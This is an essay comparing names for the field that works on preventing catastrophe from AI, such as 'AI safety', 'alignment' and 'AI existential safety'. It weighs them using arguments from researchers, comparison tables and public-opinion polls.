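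In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch recalls another advantage of the label "AI safety". Before about 2018, he says, computer scientists found it hard to discuss bad outcomes at all, and people who feared extinction used the label as a euphemism. He isn't sure the euphemism was a mistake. But by 2020 he had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who takes the words literally.

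Critch also objects that "safety" usually means preventing acute harm at a particular place and time, such as a crash. AI might instead destroy humanity over several years, through the combined actions of many companies and governments, none of which is clearly at fault. Preventing that would have as much in common with safety as with ethics, which he describes as principles that let many agents work together without ruining things for each other.

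Byrnes prefers "AGI safety" to "AI alignment" for three reasons. Engineers, politicians and military leaders nod and smile when they hear "safety", but don't know what "alignment" means. Much of the field's work, such as boxing an AI, limiting it to one task, or forecasting, isn't alignment. And "value alignment" sounds as if the AI should share our values, which isn't always what we want. For example, people value falling in love, but an AGI should help people fall in love instead of doing so itself.

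Readers disputed the first reason. One had heard from a friend who visited Washington that military leaders dislike the word "safety", supposedly because they want weapons that make people unsafe. Another reader found this hard to believe, and someone pointed out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has programmes called Safe Genes and Safe Documents. This evidence is anecdotal, but what later happened to the word in government suggests that Byrnes was too optimistic about politicians.

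"AGI safety" excludes self-driving cars, which is an advantage for someone worried about extinction. But as Byrnes uses the term, it also excludes deliberate misuse. If an evil person uses an AGI to kill everyone and the AGI works as intended, that still counts as successful AGI safety. Byrnes admits that this sounds odd, but compares it to "nuclear weapons safety", which doesn't cover an authorised launch. The label also assumes that the danger will come from AGI. Critch and Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that an AI system might cause human extinction without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence.

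### "Alignment", "delegation" and "friendliness"

Critch (2020) judged labels by their "staying power" in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020. He predicted that "alignment" was relatively unlikely to drift, because its technical and everyday meanings matched. However, its meaning did drift after InstructGPT appeared less than two years later.

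The prediction was more accurate than it looks, because Critch's definition covers succeeding in doing what someone wants as well as trying to, and a chatbot that follows instructions does succeed. The term "intent alignment" would restore the distinction between trying and succeeding, but only if people keep including the word "intent".

Critch thought AI researchers were unlikely to adopt the broad sense of "alignment", in which the technology as a whole serves human values, because they had already settled on the narrow sense and "AI governance" already covered much of the broad one. He suggested "humanitarian AI governance" or "civilizational alignment" instead. These terms make the intended beneficiary clearer than "outcome alignment" does, but they leave just as much room for argument about what a good outcome is.

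"Alignment" also presupposes part of the solution, because it implies that the way to avoid disaster is to match an AI to somebody's wishes. Critch's counterexample is pollution. Nobody wants everyone else to pollute the air, but each person gains by driving to work, and the harm is spread across the whole population. Many AIs could likewise each serve their own user faithfully and together make the world unliveable. Byrnes has a different worry, which is that the term presupposes the target. Perhaps someone could build an AGI that just wants to design a better solar cell, and it would have the motivation its designers intended without being aligned to anyone's values in general.

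Critch and Krueger organise their report around "delegation", in which one or more people hand a task to one or more AI systems. Alignment research has mostly dealt with one person and one AI. With several of each, it is unclear whether "aligned" means that every AI serves its own user or that the whole group has good effects. "Delegation" avoids that ambiguity and doesn't presuppose a particular solution. But it would be a poor name for the field because it doesn't suggest that anything could go wrong.

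These distinctions changed at least one person's mind. In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blogger who had heard Critch's interview describes having assumed without question that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe. The blogger doubts they could have framed the question properly without a separate term for existential safety. This is some of the most direct testimony that vocabulary affects what people believe about AI. But it is only one case, and Critch had given arguments as well as new terms, so the arguments may have been the main reason for the change.

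A few people still defend "friendliness", the field's oldest label. One commenter argues that an ant shouldn't care whether a vastly superior being is aligned with its goals, as long as it is friendly to ants. "Friendly" describes a lasting disposition better than "aligned". But it also suggests an AI with pleasant manners, which chatbots already have, and like "alignment" it implies that the whole solution lies within the AI.

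### "AI existential safety"

The term "AI existential safety" specifies a goal but not a method. A treaty, a way to shut down a system and a theory of AI motives can all contribute to that goal. Critch argues that the separate name also helps people who study alignment for ordinary reasons, because the word "alignment" then doesn't "secretly mean" preventing extinction.

The label also addresses Soares's complaint about safe but useless AI, because it refers to the safety of humanity rather than just the machine. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch compares keeping a car on the road with making sure that "humanity doesn't crash". A developer who built an inert machine couldn't claim to have made humanity safe.

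The weaknesses of "AI existential safety" are mostly social. Critch and Krueger note that the idea of AI as an existential risk first became popular in science fiction, which puts some academics off. One participant in the 2023 debate over "alignment" warned that people easily shorten the label to "AI safety", which brings back the original imprecision.

### What counts as existential?

The word "existential" causes more trouble than the rest of the label. Bostrom gave the standard definition, which covers both the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), refers instead to risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, Ord includes a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover and a permanent dystopia.

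Billions of people could therefore be alive after an existential catastrophe. Someone new to the term will probably assume that it means extinction. Wei Dai suggested "AI x-safety" as a clearer alternative to "alignment" but noted that the term covers disasters that aren't literally existential.

| What happens | Existential catastrophe (Bostrom) | Human extinction | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
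| AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills everyone and builds a flourishing civilisation | Arguably not, since intelligent life from Earth goes on | Yes | Yes |
| A few thousand people survive but never rebuild | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dictator uses AI to rule the world forever | Yes, if the loss is drastic enough | No | Yes, if lost freedom counts as well as deaths |
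| An engineered plague kills a billion people, and society recovers | No | No | Yes |

The second row shows that the definition can also be narrower than listeners expect. Someone who says AI poses no existential risk might mean that our successors will be wonderful, which would do little to reassure people who hope humans will survive alongside them.

In 2020 Critch tried to remove the ambiguity by using "existential risk" only for human extinction. He proposed "societal-scale risk" for other enormous disasters, such as a permanent totalitarian regime or vast numbers of suffering AIs. He said people disagree much more about which futures are as bad as extinction than about whether humans still exist. He thought a clear definition was especially important in computer science, where researchers distrust vague concepts. He also didn't want people trying to prevent a permanent dictatorship to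 split over whether it would be worse than death. Critch and Krueger likewise focused on extinction because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone wants to avoid it.

Extinction has unclear cases too. *The Need for Better Terminology* asks whether humanity would be extinct if everyone replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind. But such cases are much rarer than disagreements about what counts as a drastic loss of potential.

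Two months after the interview, Critch adopted a definition of AI existential safety that also covers risks as morally significant as extinction. He called it a bit more general than his earlier one and fairly consistent with Bostrom's, but it requires people to decide which outcomes are as bad as extinction, the argument he had wanted to avoid. If a careful advocate of a label can define it in two ways within a year, other people will probably define it in different ways too.

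There is a good reason for the broad definition, however, because a permanent tyranny would be a terrible outcome even if nobody died. People who worked only on extinction might neglect that outcome or even promote it as a safety measure. "Existential" also has a looser everyday use, as when executives call a new competitor an existential threat to their company, so the word could weaken just as "safety" did. One participant in the 2023 debate expected "catastrophic risk" to become diluted and thought the same could happen to "existential risk", but considered it less likely.

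### "Extinction risk", "catastrophic risk" and blunter terms

"Extinction risk" is the clearest of these terms and the hardest to dilute, because nobody can plausibly call a data leak an extinction. It suits people who mean that everyone might die, but it is wrong for people who also fear a permanent dictatorship and makes their case easier to dismiss. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed Americans' objections to a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 23.4 percent of cases, people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, but some of them agreed that it might pose other risks.

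"Catastrophic risk" would include those people. It covers a plague that kills a billion people as well as one that kills everybody, so researchers can work together without agreeing on whether anyone would survive. But it has no obvious lower limit, and it doesn't distinguish recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones, which is the most important distinction for someone who cares mainly about the far future.

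Even the people it was meant for disagree about "AI notkilleveryoneism", the deliberately clumsy alternative to "alignment". One reader of Grietzer's essay on "alignment" recommended using it wherever a writer could get away with it. Another strongly disagreed, arguing that most people find the idea of AI killing everyone far-fetched even in respectable academic language, and that a joke name would make journalists take the worry less seriously. The second reader is right about any document meant to influence a government, though among friends the term is at least clear.

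"AI risk" is respectable but vague. It can mean any danger from AI, though many people in the field have used it to mean an accident with a superintelligence. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this makes people who don't believe in superintelligence seem to disagree more than they do. They may still worry about accidents with weaker systems, but will reject "AI risk" if it means the end of the world. The essay recommended "AI accidents", which would cover everything from a household robot cooking the cat for dinner to a global disaster.

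Commenters saw problems with the label "AI accidents". An AI researcher might agree that accidents matter while thinking only of car accidents, and the person asking might then count this as support for work on superintelligence. Another commenter recalled that chemists had rebranded their work as nanotechnology when funding was available for it, and expected computer scientists to rebrand theirs as AI safety for the same reason. As the essay acknowledged, "AI accidents" also leaves out deliberate misuse.

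The table rates the main candidates as names for preventing an existential catastrophe.

| Label | Names the goal? | Excludes easy substitutes? | Resists dilution? | Clear to outsiders? | Leaves the solution open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Partly: catastrophe is one harm among many | No: a polite chatbot counts | No: it already covers car crashes | Mostly: a plain word, but now a political one | Yes: any way of preventing harm fits |
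| AGI safety | Partly: Byrnes's version omits deliberate misuse | Partly: excludes cars, but not a useless AGI | Partly: companies can lower the bar for "AGI" | Partly: "AGI" needs explaining | Mostly: any method fits, but only for AGI |
| Alignment | Partly: it doesn't specify with whom | No: following instructions counts | No: companies use it for chatbots | No: newcomers can't guess the meaning | No: it implies matching AI to someone's wishes |
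| Intent alignment | No: the user may intend harm | Partly: excludes mere competence, but not today's helpful chatbots | Partly: people drop "intent" | No: it needs a definition | No: it concerns only the AI's motives |
| Outcome alignment | Yes: it requires good results | No: almost any project can promise them | No: "good" stretches easily | Partly: people disagree about "good" | Mostly: any route to good results fits |
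| AI existential safety | Yes: it refers to humanity's survival and future | Mostly: a harmless AI alone doesn't protect humanity | Partly: people drop "existential" | Partly: many will hear only "extinction" | Yes: treaties count as well as engineering |
| AI notkilleveryoneism | Partly: omits disasters with survivors | Mostly: good manners don't qualify | Yes: no company would advertise it | Partly: clear, but sounds like a joke | Yes: anything that keeps people alive fits |
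| Friendliness | Partly: describes the AI, not the future | No: a charming chatbot seems friendly | No: the everyday meaning takes over | No: the everyday meaning misleads | No: it assumes a kindly AI is the answer |
| AI risk | Partly: covers every danger | No: reducing any small risk counts | No: it has no lower limit | Partly: some think of science fiction | Yes: it names only a problem |

"AI existential safety" is the best label overall, mainly because it refers to humanity instead of a machine and doesn't favour one kind of solution. It suits a research programme or a grant, where there is room to define it. It is much less suitable for a headline or a short conversation with a minister, who may never hear the definition. "AI could kill everyone" or "AI could let a small group rule permanently" is clearer than any label in those settings.

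### What polls can and can't show

Polls would be a better guide to what outsiders understand than the guesses of people in the field, but most polls vary too many things at once. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement signed by hundreds of researchers and company leaders, and several groups have used it in surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares two of these surveys, and Rethink Priorities ran a third.

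| Who answered | Agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
|---|---|
| 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | 70% |
| US public, surveyed by Rethink Priorities | 59%, with 26% disagreeing |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% |

The voters and the students saw identical wording, yet their answers differed by about 30 percentage points. Random sampling error would be about 3 points for the voters and 6 for the students, so it can't explain the gap. The students were younger, came from one university and answered later. Since results can differ this much when the wording is the same, a gap between two polls with different wording doesn't show that the wording caused it.

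*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys of Americans, published or conducted this year, that used different questions to measure general opinion of AI. Pew offered a middle answer, such as being equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent chose it. Another 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

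Roser concludes that wording matters but doesn't change the overall picture, since negative views were more common in all five surveys. This is convincing evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about wording, because the surveys used different people, dates and methods as well as different questions. Even Pew's own surveys differ in both date and wording. In 2021 Pew gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs"; in 2026 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Negative answers went from about twice as common as positive ones to more than five times as common. Five years of news about AI probably explain most of the change, but the new wording may have contributed.

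In a separate poll in September 2026, Quinnipiac avoided jargon and asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Most people can apparently understand the worry without the term "existential risk". But "could potentially" makes it easy to express concern, and the answers don't show how people rank this danger against others. When YouGov asked people in 2023 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only about 17 percent picked AI or robots, while 55 percent picked nuclear war.

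Concern about survival may not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate extinction to their own lives.

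Advocates of "AI existential safety" should take this result seriously, but it doesn't settle the choice of label. The test compared topics rather than labels, so people who ignored a message about extinction might have ignored it under any name. A field also shouldn't call itself "AI child protection" just to mobilise more people if its work is different, because a label should first of all name the field's real goal.

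Two informal Twitter polls are even weaker evidence. In one, mentioned above, respondents split about evenly over whether "alignment" meant aimability or goalcraft. In the other, a critic of the term asked whether people would want an AI aligned with a form of utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. About 70 percent said no. The critic guessed that this included more than a quarter of the utilitarians who voted, and argued that "alignment" is therefore the wrong name for what people want. Each poll reached only people who happened to follow or notice the account that posted it, and the second was about what people wanted an AI to do, not what they thought "alignment" meant. The first does show that people interested enough to answer disagreed about the word's meaning.

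### Naming the specific problem

Some people in the field expect every successful name to get diluted. If they are right, the search for a better label is hopeless, and researchers should instead say which problem they work on. In 2023, Krueger recommended that people describe their technical work directly and keep "existential safety" for the larger problem and the community that cares about it. He didn't think anyone could yet say clearly which technical research belongs to existential safety, and he preferred open debate about how each project might help.

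Following this advice would make many claims easier to check. A critic can test the claim that a model now refuses 95 percent of requests for help with bioweapons, up from 80 percent, but not the claim that a developer "improved our model's alignment," which could mean many different things. Readers are also unlikely to mistake the specific claim for a solution to AI takeover. The advice doesn't require everyone to adopt a new vocabulary at the same time, which Dai and Christiano's attempt to agree on terms failed to achieve.

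It has drawbacks, though. Universities, funders and conferences need names for groups of problems, and a student who has never heard of "eliciting latent knowledge" needs a broader term to search for. The meanings of specific terms can also drift. More seriously, people can only name the problems they have already noticed. If every grant had to go to a well-defined problem, the ones Dai calls illegible would get even less attention. Critics who think the existing list of problems is wrong would also have trouble describing their work.

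Krueger's version partly avoids this because it keeps a name for the goal. A researcher could say, "I study whether models can tell when we are testing them, because I think that matters for preventing human extinction." A listener who doubts the connection then knows which claim to dispute.
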